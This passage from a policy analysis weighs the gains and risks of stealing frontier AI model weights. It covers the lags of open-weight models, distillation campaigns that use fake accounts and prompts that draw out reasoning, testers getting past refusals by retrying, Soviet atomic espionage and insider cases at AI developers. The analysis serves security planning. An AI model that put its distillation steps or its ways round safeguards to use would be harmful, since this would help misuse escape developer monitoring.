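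- how much computing power the thief has to run it
- how long it would have taken the thief to get an equally good model without stealing
- how much the thief benefits from escaping the developer's safeguards and monitoring

What a thief gains from a stolen model depends on several factors, and a shortfall in one can cancel out the others. For example, a thief without the hardware to run the model gains nothing, however good the model is.

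A successful ransomware gang could afford the computing power to run a stolen model. A two-terabyte model fills the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each and needs some working space, so 16 chips is a reasonable minimum. At $4 an hour per chip, renting them comes to about $46,000 a month. One set of 16 chips can handle many requests at once and is probably enough for breaking into companies. A state that wanted the model to work for thousands of engineers and analysts would need thousands of such sets. A state short of chips could run fewer copies, and stealing the model would also free the chips it would otherwise have used for training.

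### How far behind the free models are

For most thieves, the obvious alternative to stealing a model is using an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how far these models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs and breaking codes, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months and treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

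The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar figures. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. CAISI compares the model's overall ability to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

These lags show how long a stolen model would have given a thief an advantage. A gang that stole Opus 4.6 on its release day in February would have stayed ahead of gangs with free models for about four months on short hacking tasks, and for longer on long attacks. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

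The published lags start from the day a company releases a model, but the company has the weights earlier. A thief who steals the weights before the release also gains those extra weeks or months. The comparison omits models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The published lags therefore underestimate what someone with access to a developer's internal systems could gain.

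In August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which it had trained on hacking exercises. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Z.ai delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to selected partners at first, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

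Those scores came from the company selling the model, but a competitor's tests were consistent with them. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported at the end of September that Anthropic had found such abilities in GLM-5.3, along with weak safeguards that make harmful content easy to obtain. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and accuses it of distillation, so it isn't neutral, though companies rarely exaggerate how good a rival's product is. If "Mythos-class" means the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind at hacking.

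The lag is probably longer for work other than hacking. KrASIA describes Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as progress in a narrower set of abilities that doesn't put the company ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly. A thief might therefore gain more from a stolen model by using it for research or weapons design than for hacking.

A lag in months also doesn't measure what new abilities a thief would gain. A thief who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have gained the ability to take over a network like the one in AISI's Zero Energy test, however few months separate the models. At another time, the same number of months might bring only slightly better code.

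### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company that doesn't want to wait for free models to improve can try distillation. The largest campaigns work roughly like this:

1. Proxy services, which the trade calls transfer stations, open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys.
2. The company sends requests through these accounts, worded so that the model writes out its reasoning as well as its answer.
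3. It saves the exchanges and filters out the bad ones, sometimes with the help of the model it is copying.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

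Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The biggest campaign in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen model. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, cites an earlier letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

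The denial has come from the Chinese government, not from Alibaba, as none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had responded similarly to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

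Distillation is a normal technique, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic traced the accounts to Alibaba, though the three US agencies also named Alibaba.

A distilled model is worth less to a thief than stolen weights, because the distiller needs a good model to start from and chips to train it, and gets only some of the original's ability. Still, in its own experiments, Anthropic found large improvements in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The copy also lacks the original's safeguards, so a company that publishes it gives criminals a model without them.

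Distillers can copy only models they can query. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted customers. Customers have no access to Model 2, so anyone who wants to copy a model like that has to get inside the company.

Distillers also target the models with the weakest defences. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skill from Fable but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. When there are many equally capable developers, one with poor defences can undo the precautions of the rest. Merging the developers would not remove the problem completely, because Opus 4.6 was an older model that Anthropic itself still sold.

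### What a criminal group gains

A gang in 2026 chooses between a free model whose safeguards hardly slow it down and a better commercial model with working safeguards. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software. Free models also cost less to run. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

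Gangs also use commercial models, often through someone else's account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such access lasts until someone notices, and the model provider's filters still apply.

Stolen weights would give a gang the commercial model's capabilities without its filters, and nobody could cut off the gang's access. In hacking, that model is a few months ahead of those the gang could download. This lead has some value, but a patient gang can wait for the next free model and avoid the risk of theft. AISI's results cover only hacking. A group that wanted help with a biological weapon might gain much more, because a stolen copy comes without the classifiers that block such requests.

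The theft could harm everyone else far more than it benefits the gang. A gang that couldn't make good use of the weights might sell them to several buyers or post them online, where any other criminal could download the frontier model for free.

### What a rival state gains

Anthropic treats the danger from rival states separately from cyberattacks and biological weapons. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. A state like China already has developers close to the frontier, so a stolen model adds to its capabilities only to the extent that it is better than their best model. If their best model is secret, outsiders will overestimate how much the state gains.

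This state gains less from removing the safeguards, since it can train its own model to do whatever it wants. It may gain more from secrecy. Anthropic watched an operator it links to a Russian espionage group use Claude to plan and carry out break-ins, and was able to identify more than 20 target organisations. If the operator had run a stolen copy on its own machines, no company could have seen the target list or cut off its access.

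The Russian case also shows that states differ in what they gain from a stolen model. A state without a leading AI developer has to rely on the same free models as a gang, so stealing a better one improves its capability by about as much as it would improve a gang's. But the state has far more money, more computing power and a long list of targets, so it can do much more harm with the same improvement.

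A state with good developers can also use the stolen model to improve its own. It could distil the stolen model without limit, read its reasoning in full and inspect its internal computations. It could also study the weights to find inputs that make the original misbehave, which would be a serious problem if a rival government relied on that model. These uses take skilled researchers and time, so they are of little use to a gang.

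### Closing other routes

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that the company's defences against misuse make stealing its weights more attractive. Stricter checks on customers, limits on private use without data retention, and protection against distillation all make it harder to use Claude without safeguards any other way.

Better defences against distillation can lead a state to choose theft even if theft gets no easier. Suppose a state values a frontier model at $1 billion and expects stealing it to cost $600 million in effort and consequences, for a net gain of $400 million. A distilled copy is worth $600 million to the state and costs $100 million to make, so distillation has a net gain of $500 million and the state prefers it. If better defences raise the cost of distillation to $300 million, its net gain falls to $300 million and the state prefers theft.

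The argument depends on a single decision-maker choosing one route. In practice, a company's engineers would run the distillation and an intelligence agency would run the theft, each with its own budget. A government may well want both. Closing one route would change the budget for the other only if somebody senior moved money between them. Any such effect is probably small so far, because in August Anthropic was applying its newest distillation defences only to Fable 5 and did not yet consider them highly robust.

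Stopping distillation could affect gangs as well, because some free models may owe part of their ability to it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. If the researchers are right and US companies managed to stop distillation, free models would fall further behind, and a stolen model would be worth more to everyone who relies on free ones. That is a reason to strengthen weight security along with the other defences, but a poor reason to leave distillation alone, since a distiller gets much of the benefit of a theft with less effort.

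If a sole developer blocked distillation and every other route to its best model, outsiders could get it only by stealing it. With several equal developers, someone who fails to distill one developer's model can try another's, as Z.ai did, so the temptation to steal would grow more slowly.

### What the weights leave out

A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model but doesn't learn from them how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this immediate use with the "generative advantage" of algorithmic insights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model with people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication could have used it to improve every later model, even though they would have had no model to run.

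A thief who has only the weights soon has an old model, and has to steal again or build a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power to match a competitor with current methods. Leading developers also increase their training computing power about fivefold each year.

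Distillers behave as if old models lose value quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax moved its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

Stolen insights, such as training methods, are worth most to an organisation with chips, data and good engineers. A gang could hardly use a training method itself, though it could sell it to someone who can. The value of insights therefore varies even more between thieves than the value of weights does.

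It is hard to tell how much of a developer's progress comes from its own insights. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the model's efficiency at least partly to algorithmic innovations. But the figure excludes earlier research, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The US agencies say it also excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's low reported cost is weaker evidence that better methods can replace money.

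Stolen weights are also more useful than they were for learning a developer's insights. A specialist can read some of the developer's innovations from the weights, and a model that is good at AI research can help whoever holds it work out others. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and work on model architecture, as well as distilling from it. According to Axios, Anthropic also saw signs in August that its models' ability to do AI research was accelerating. A thief who stole such a model could use it for research as well as offer it as a product, and might need to steal fewer of the developer's secrets.

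Insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because an engineer can explain an important idea in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an idea as compact as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND's second security level for weights already keeps the files off laptops, which removes many ways of stealing them, but no comparable rule can stop researchers from carrying ideas in their heads.

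Staff also need the ideas to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that spying through people was highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. A rival can even gain some insights from outside, by seeing that a new kind of model works and trying to reproduce it.

The main defence is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that one employee can betray only a part. At the second security level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, remote work is forbidden, and staff might live on site. Dividing research this way greatly hinders AI development because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A developer may well secure its weights to a higher level than its insights.

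The gain from stealing insights also depends partly on how many developers there are. Competitors of equal ability have probably found many of the same methods, or soon will, so stealing one developer's secrets gains a thief less than stealing those of a sole leader. But competitors also hire one another's staff, and more people know each method.

### A twelve-month lead and a two-month lead

Suppose a single Western developer is 12 months ahead of a rival state's best developer. Now suppose instead that five Western developers have equally good models and are two months ahead of the same state. In both cases, the state's companies publish their models three months after finishing them, so a gang using those free models is 15 months behind the single leader or five months behind the five developers. These leads stay constant unless someone steals a model.

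A thief whose best alternative is *g* months behind the stolen model gains *g* months of progress on the day of the theft. The advantage shrinks as the alternative improves, to *g* − *t* after *t* months and to zero after *g* months. If the thief needs *d* months to get the model running, the total advantage over time is the area of a triangle, (*g* − *d*)²/2. When *d* is one month, the totals are as follows.

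| Thief | Sole leader | One of five equals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 60.5 | 0.5 | 121 |
| Gang with free models | 98 | 8 | about 12 |

To the state, a 12-month lead is worth 121 times as much as a two-month lead, though it is only six times as long. A thief with the longer lead starts further ahead and stays ahead for longer, which alone would make the lead worth 36 times as much. The month of preparation accounts for the rest, because it uses up half of the shorter lead but only a twelfth of the longer one. These totals leave out computing power, so they are not a fair comparison between the state and the gang, because the state could use its advantage on a far larger scale.

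The gang also gains less by stealing from one of the five equal developers, but only because free models are then closer to the frontier. A group that could use only models two years behind the frontier would gain 264.5 in either case, because the number of developers wouldn't affect its alternatives.

If harm is proportional to these totals, dispersal reduces the expected harm from the state unless it makes theft by the state more than 121 times as likely, which is impossible if the state's chance of stealing from the sole leader is above about 0.8%. Dispersal increases the expected harm from gangs if it makes theft by them more than about 12 times as likely. In the earlier illustration, 20 gangs had a 0.2% chance of stealing from a careful developer and an 18% chance of stealing from a careless one, which is about 90 times as likely. So if one of the five equals were that careless, dispersal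 could lower the expected harm from the state and raise the expected harm from gangs.

The result for the state is sensitive to two assumptions. In the formula, the advantage runs out, but a state that used the stolen model to speed up its own research might keep part of what it gained. It could do that with a model from either arrangement, but it would learn more from a model 12 months ahead.

The 12 months are also an assumption. In mid-2026, with several strong US companies competing, the best free Chinese model was four to seven months behind at hacking. A single project might extend that lead by pooling chips, or lose some of it without competitors to push it. If the project were only two months ahead of the state, its weights would be worth no more to the state than those of one of the five equals, and the comparison would depend on how likely a theft was in each arrangement.

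## Whether a sole leader draws more state intrusion

A rival state gains much more from a model that is 12 months ahead than from one that is two months ahead, so it may also try harder to steal it. Hadshar and Davidson expected a merged Western project to provoke heavier and earlier attacks. Predictions like theirs can combine three claims:

- The state runs more operations against AI developers in total, by hiring people or by taking them off other targets.
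- The state runs as many operations as before but focuses them on one developer.
- The state attacks earlier, perhaps before the developer's defences are ready.

A rise in total effort is the most worrying of these for the world, because every extra operation is another chance of theft. Focus makes theft more likely overall only if the state would otherwise have scattered its effort. Suppose that a theft takes both a recruited employee and a break-in at the same company, and that the state can make five attempts at recruitment and five at a break-in, each with a 20% chance of success. If it spreads these evenly over five developers, its chance of stealing at least one model is 18%. If it aims them all at one developer, the chance is 45%. But a state that faces five equal developers can also pick one and aim everything at it, so a sole leader gives it no new option.

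When defences are improving, a state that starts attacking earlier is more likely to succeed. If a determined state has a 30% chance of success this year, 15% next year and 5% the year after, it has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once if it starts now and only 5% if it waits until the third year. However, the model it steals may be weaker if it succeeds early.

The claims predict different patterns once one developer pulls ahead:

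| Claim | Operations against the leader | Operations against all developers together | First operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More total effort | More | More | No change |
| Focus | More | No change | No change |
| Earlier attacks | More at first, fewer later | No change over the whole period | Earlier |

The leader's own security records can't settle the question, because under all three claims the leader would at some point see more attacks. A better model also attracts more thieves, however many developers there are. The most useful figures would cover the months after a government announced a merger and before the merged project had trained anything, because capability would not yet have changed. Only the state doing the stealing has a full count of its operations, and states keep records of them secret for decades. Historians have seen part of the records for one comparable case, the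 Soviet theft of American atomic secrets.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) counts at least four Soviet spies at its weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Other spies worked elsewhere in the project or for its British and Canadian partners. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951), a study for the US Congress, describes what the spies known at the time had given away.

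| Spy | Workplace | What reached Moscow | When the authorities found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | New York, Los Alamos, later Britain | The main process for enriching uranium, the design of the plutonium bomb, early ideas for a hydrogen bomb | About 1949 |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | Los Alamos | Data on the plutonium bomb that confirmed and added to Fuchs's | By the 1950s |
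| David Greenglass, machinist | Los Alamos | Sketches of explosive parts, a diagram of the bomb, lists of staff | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer, engineer | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Something, but historians don't know what | 1954–55 |
| Allan Nunn May, physicist | Montreal | Uranium samples and a general report on the project | 1945–46 |

The list is incomplete. For example, the MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* is about Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist whom the government never indicted for espionage.

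Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union range from months to years. The Joint Committee estimated at least 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists has cited estimates of about two years. The historian David Holloway thought the secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets would have built a bomb anyway, but much more slowly and at greater cost. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, says in the comments below his essay *Why spy?* (2015) that the time saved is difficult to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work themselves.

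The Joint Committee didn't know about Hall or Seborer, but that needn't make its figure too low, since Hall's material overlapped with Fuchs's. A bigger weakness is that in 1951 its staff could know little about what was delaying the Soviet project, which was often a shortage of material. This matters because a stolen design can save no more time than the design work would have added to the schedule. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. The first Soviet bomb used the stolen American design and was still about two years behind Kurchatov's schedule.

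### When the Soviet effort grew

Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets before any country had a clear lead. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Britain had only just decided to build one, and President Roosevelt had approved only exploratory work. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, Haynes says that Moscow later told its New York station that Britain, America and Germany were all racing for a bomb, and ordered it to make the subject a leading priority. This counts against the idea that only a sole leader attracts this kind of attention.

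Despite the high priority, the Soviet effort stayed small until August 1945. Moscow did nothing with the MAUD report for about a year, because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In early 1945 the bomb project still employed about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, many of them in uranium mines.

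Stalin reacted to a working atomic bomb, and one built by either of two competing American projects would have shocked him just as much. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to the announcement of a merger. Soviet physicists recommended developing one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act. After President Truman publicly announced that the United States would build one, Stalin signed two decrees to speed up the Soviet work, both before the end of February 1950. The Americans had no hydrogen bomb yet, so he was responding to a declared national effort. This partly supports the claim that a merger would provoke China.

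It is only partial because the Soviets expanded their own research, not their spying inside the American project, which had already shrunk. In late 1945 the defection of Elizabeth Bentley, one of their agents, led the KGB to shut down many of its American networks. By 1947 Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had left Los Alamos, and the KGB's headquarters was complaining that it had few atomic sources left. It asked its officers to find out whether Seborer could go back. A provoked state may want to steal more but be unable to for years if its operations depend on people who happen to have the right jobs. A state that relies on hacking could probably expand its spying faster.

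### Why guards and compartments did not stop the spies

According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the Army surrounded the technical area at Los Alamos with a fence nine and a half feet high, with an alarm and floodlights. Military police checked passes, censors read the mail and security men watched the nearby towns. Across the whole Manhattan Project, agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). They investigated Protestant clergymen who had mentioned uranium-235 in their sermons, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. But according to Wellerstein, they caught no spies at Los Alamos.

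Most of these measures were meant to keep outsiders out and information in, but the spies were employees with valid passes who could meet a courier on a trip to town. They had also volunteered, so there was no recruitment to detect. The Americans admitted Fuchs because the British government vouched for him, and made no inquiries of their own. The US government also did not realise how determined its Soviet ally was to steal the project's secrets, according to a New York Times story reposted by Batvinis (2014) in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*.

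The project divided its secrets into compartments, but only loosely within Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, thought scientists had to talk freely to make progress, and he held a weekly colloquium for them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, objected, and the two agreed to exclude technicians. Groves also forbade the laboratory to discuss engineering details from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. That rule was little use against Fuchs, who had worked on the enrichment process in New York before he moved to Los Alamos. Greenglass was only a machinist, but he picked up information far beyond his job. Stricter compartments would probably have stopped Greenglass. To stop Fuchs, Groves would have had to exclude a leading theorist from the theoretical work, which would have delayed the bomb.

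None of these failures happened because the project was the only one of its kind. Two rival American projects would together have employed more physicists and machinists, and probably more Soviet sympathisers. But a monopoly may give some employees a motive to leak. In old age, Hall said he had spied to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation, since Hall was 19 when he decided to spy and had decades to improve the story. If it is partly true, a sole AI leader could lose secrets to idealistic employees even if no state increased its efforts to steal them.

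### Stealing ideas and stealing a file

Fuchs and the others mostly stole ideas, so their case is a better precedent for the theft of algorithmic insights than for the theft of weights. Fuchs could write down at night what he had worked on during the day and hand it over piece by piece, because each piece was useful on its own. A tenth of a weight file will not run, and nobody can memorise terabytes, so a thief has to get the whole file past controls that can measure or block it. Limits on outgoing data and approval by a second person would not have stopped Fuchs, but they can stop an engineer from copying weights.

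Stolen weights, however, would be useful sooner than stolen atomic secrets were. The Soviet Union needed four years, uranium mines and a new industry to turn its reports from Los Alamos into a bomb. A state with enough chips could be running a stolen model within weeks. It could also test immediately whether the model was genuine, whereas Beria hesitated over excellent reports because he thought they might be false. The thief would not need to understand the model either. A technician with the right access could steal the weights, while only a few people at Los Alamos knew enough to give Moscow the information that Fuchs did.

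Comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore overstates how hard it has to be to stop insiders from stealing a weight file, and understates the damage one successful theft would do. It is a better guide to what prompts a state to act.

### Intrusions and insiders at AI developers

A hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, relays the New York Times's account, which rests on anonymous sources. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, and the public learned of the breach from the newspaper 15 months later. The company's executives had not gone to the police because they did not think a foreign government was involved. They may have been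 right, but the police were best placed to check.

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors first said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, then raised the number to more than 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files included designs for Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They contained know-how about infrastructure, and no upload limit sized to stop the theft of a multi-terabyte model would have caught them. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese company and founded another.

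In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. According to the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing against the remaining convictions, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

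No court has found that a state directed Ding, so the case is poor evidence about how a state chooses its targets. It does show that a disorganised employee could copy secrets for a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* adds three incidents at Anthropic in 2026. In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The March leaks needed no attacker, and the April group used the model without permission but did not steal its weights.

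### Whether thieves want the leader or the easiest target

These cases fit both explanations. OpenAI was probably the most prominent AI developer in early 2023, but the hacker got into a discussion forum, not the systems that held the models. The group that reached Mythos Preview went after one of the world's best models on its first day and got in through a contractor. Ding stole from Google because he worked there. Z.ai's distillers tried Anthropic's Fable first, then turned to less protected models.

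The Soviet case suggests how the two motives, value and ease, combine. Moscow wanted the bomb because of its value, but where it got the secrets depended on where its sympathisers worked. Its first good source was in London because it already had a spy there. If states choose among AI developers in the same way, they will consider the leading developers and target the easiest one first. A sole leader would be the only candidate, so a state would have to attack it however good its defences were. With several equal developers, the state could leave the best protected one alone.

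To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which the leader was not the easiest target. They could check whether attacks on a developer fell after it lost its lead while its security stayed the same. They could also compare two developers with equally good models and very different security. Five or six incidents, most by unidentified culprits, are too few for either comparison. Reporters also cover prominent companies more closely, so a break-in at a leading developer is more likely to become public.

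### What intelligence officials said in 2026

In September 2026 China's most senior intelligence official, Chen Yixin, publicly discussed two American AI models. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wrote in a journal of China's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and that such abilities threatened Chinese infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or mention China's own hacking.

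The article shows that the head of the ministry takes these models seriously and follows more than one developer. It also suggests a defensive motive for theft, since the ministry could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems before an attacker did. But it is hardly evidence of an actual operation, because Chen would keep any attempt to steal Mythos quiet and could have written the same article whether or not one was under way.

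American statements about theft are just as hard to use. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) noted in February that intelligence and defence officials had long warned of growing efforts by China and others to obtain American technology. Warnings this general don't show how large China's effort is. In September the NSA and other agencies published a more specific advisory, but it concerned distillation campaigns, and the agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

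Officials can also claim more than they can prove. The Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen trade secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. About seven months later, the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit China. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the State Department still imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him. The sanctions show how important AI theft has become to the US government, but they are little evidence of how much of it the Chinese government carries out.

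### Whether states already try as hard as they can

If a state already spies on every frontier developer as hard as it can, a merger can't provoke it to spy harder. Chen's choice of models from two companies fits the view that China is such a state, and so does the large number of standard operations that RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run each year. In that case, a merger might reduce the number of attacks, since there would be fewer networks to get into.

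The argument is weaker for top-priority operations, which even the most capable states have to ration between AI developers and military and political targets. If China now directs one such operation a year at AI developers and a merger led it to direct two, its total number of hacking operations would hardly change, but the number of its most dangerous attacks on AI developers would double.

Soviet history also suggests that a state may be able to do much more about something it already calls a priority. Moscow had made the bomb a leading intelligence priority during the war, and its own bomb project still grew several hundredfold after Hiroshima. Chinese leaders may have similar room to do more about AI, and a much better model might give them a reason to, whether one company had built it or five had.

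A merger by itself would therefore probably add little to the standard operations that AI developers already face. It might add one or two top-priority operations, mainly if the government announced it as a national effort to beat China. The hydrogen bomb is the best precedent for such a reaction, but it can't be used to estimate how much spying would increase.

### Thefts that nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from thefts that somebody discovered. Los Alamos had at least four Soviet spies in 1945, and the authorities had identified none of them. The public learned about Fuchs and Greenglass in 1950, about Hall in 1995 and about Seborer in 2019. The FBI first heard that Seborer was a spy from an informant in the American Communist Party, about a decade after he had worked on the bomb. If thefts from AI developers come to light as slowly, the public could learn about some 2024 thefts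 by 2029 and about others only in the 2070s or later.

Thefts that were never detected or prosecuted probably differ from the known ones. A careless employee who uploads files to his own account is easier to convict than a trained agent, so court records make insiders look clumsier than they are. A developer with poor monitoring may never notice a break-in, while a well-defended leader detects many attempts, so thieves appear to prefer leaders even if they don't. A merged project with better monitoring would also discover more attacks than the separate companies had, and its security staff could easily mistake better detection for more determined attackers.

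## Shared and government-provided security for several developers

A sole developer pays only once to design its defences, learns from every attack it faces, and can have a government's full attention. Several developers could get many of the same benefits if they shared what they know and a government helped all of them. How close they could come to a sole developer's level of security depends largely on which parts of one company's security the others can reuse.

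### What a second company can reuse

A second company can reuse knowledge almost for free. This includes the blueprint of a shielded building, the design of an enclave, software that lets researchers work without reading the weights, a written standard, and a warning about how an intruder got in. But each site has to pay for its own guards, cleared staff, hardware and people to watch the alarms. Background checks and red-team exercises, in which friendly specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, are in between, because the methods are reusable but the work has to be done at each company.

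If the reusable part costs *F* and each company's own part costs *V*, *n* companies working separately pay *n*(*F* + *V*), and *n* companies that share pay *F* + *nV*. In the earlier example, design cost $500 million and protecting one company's two sites cost $40 million. Sharing the design would cut the total for five companies from $2.7 billion to $700 million, or $140 million each. A sixth company would add $40 million.

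Developers still do much of their security work separately. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch its own staff, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building most employees can't enter. The companies could share what they have learned about where to put turnstiles, even though each needs its own.

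### A design prepared in advance

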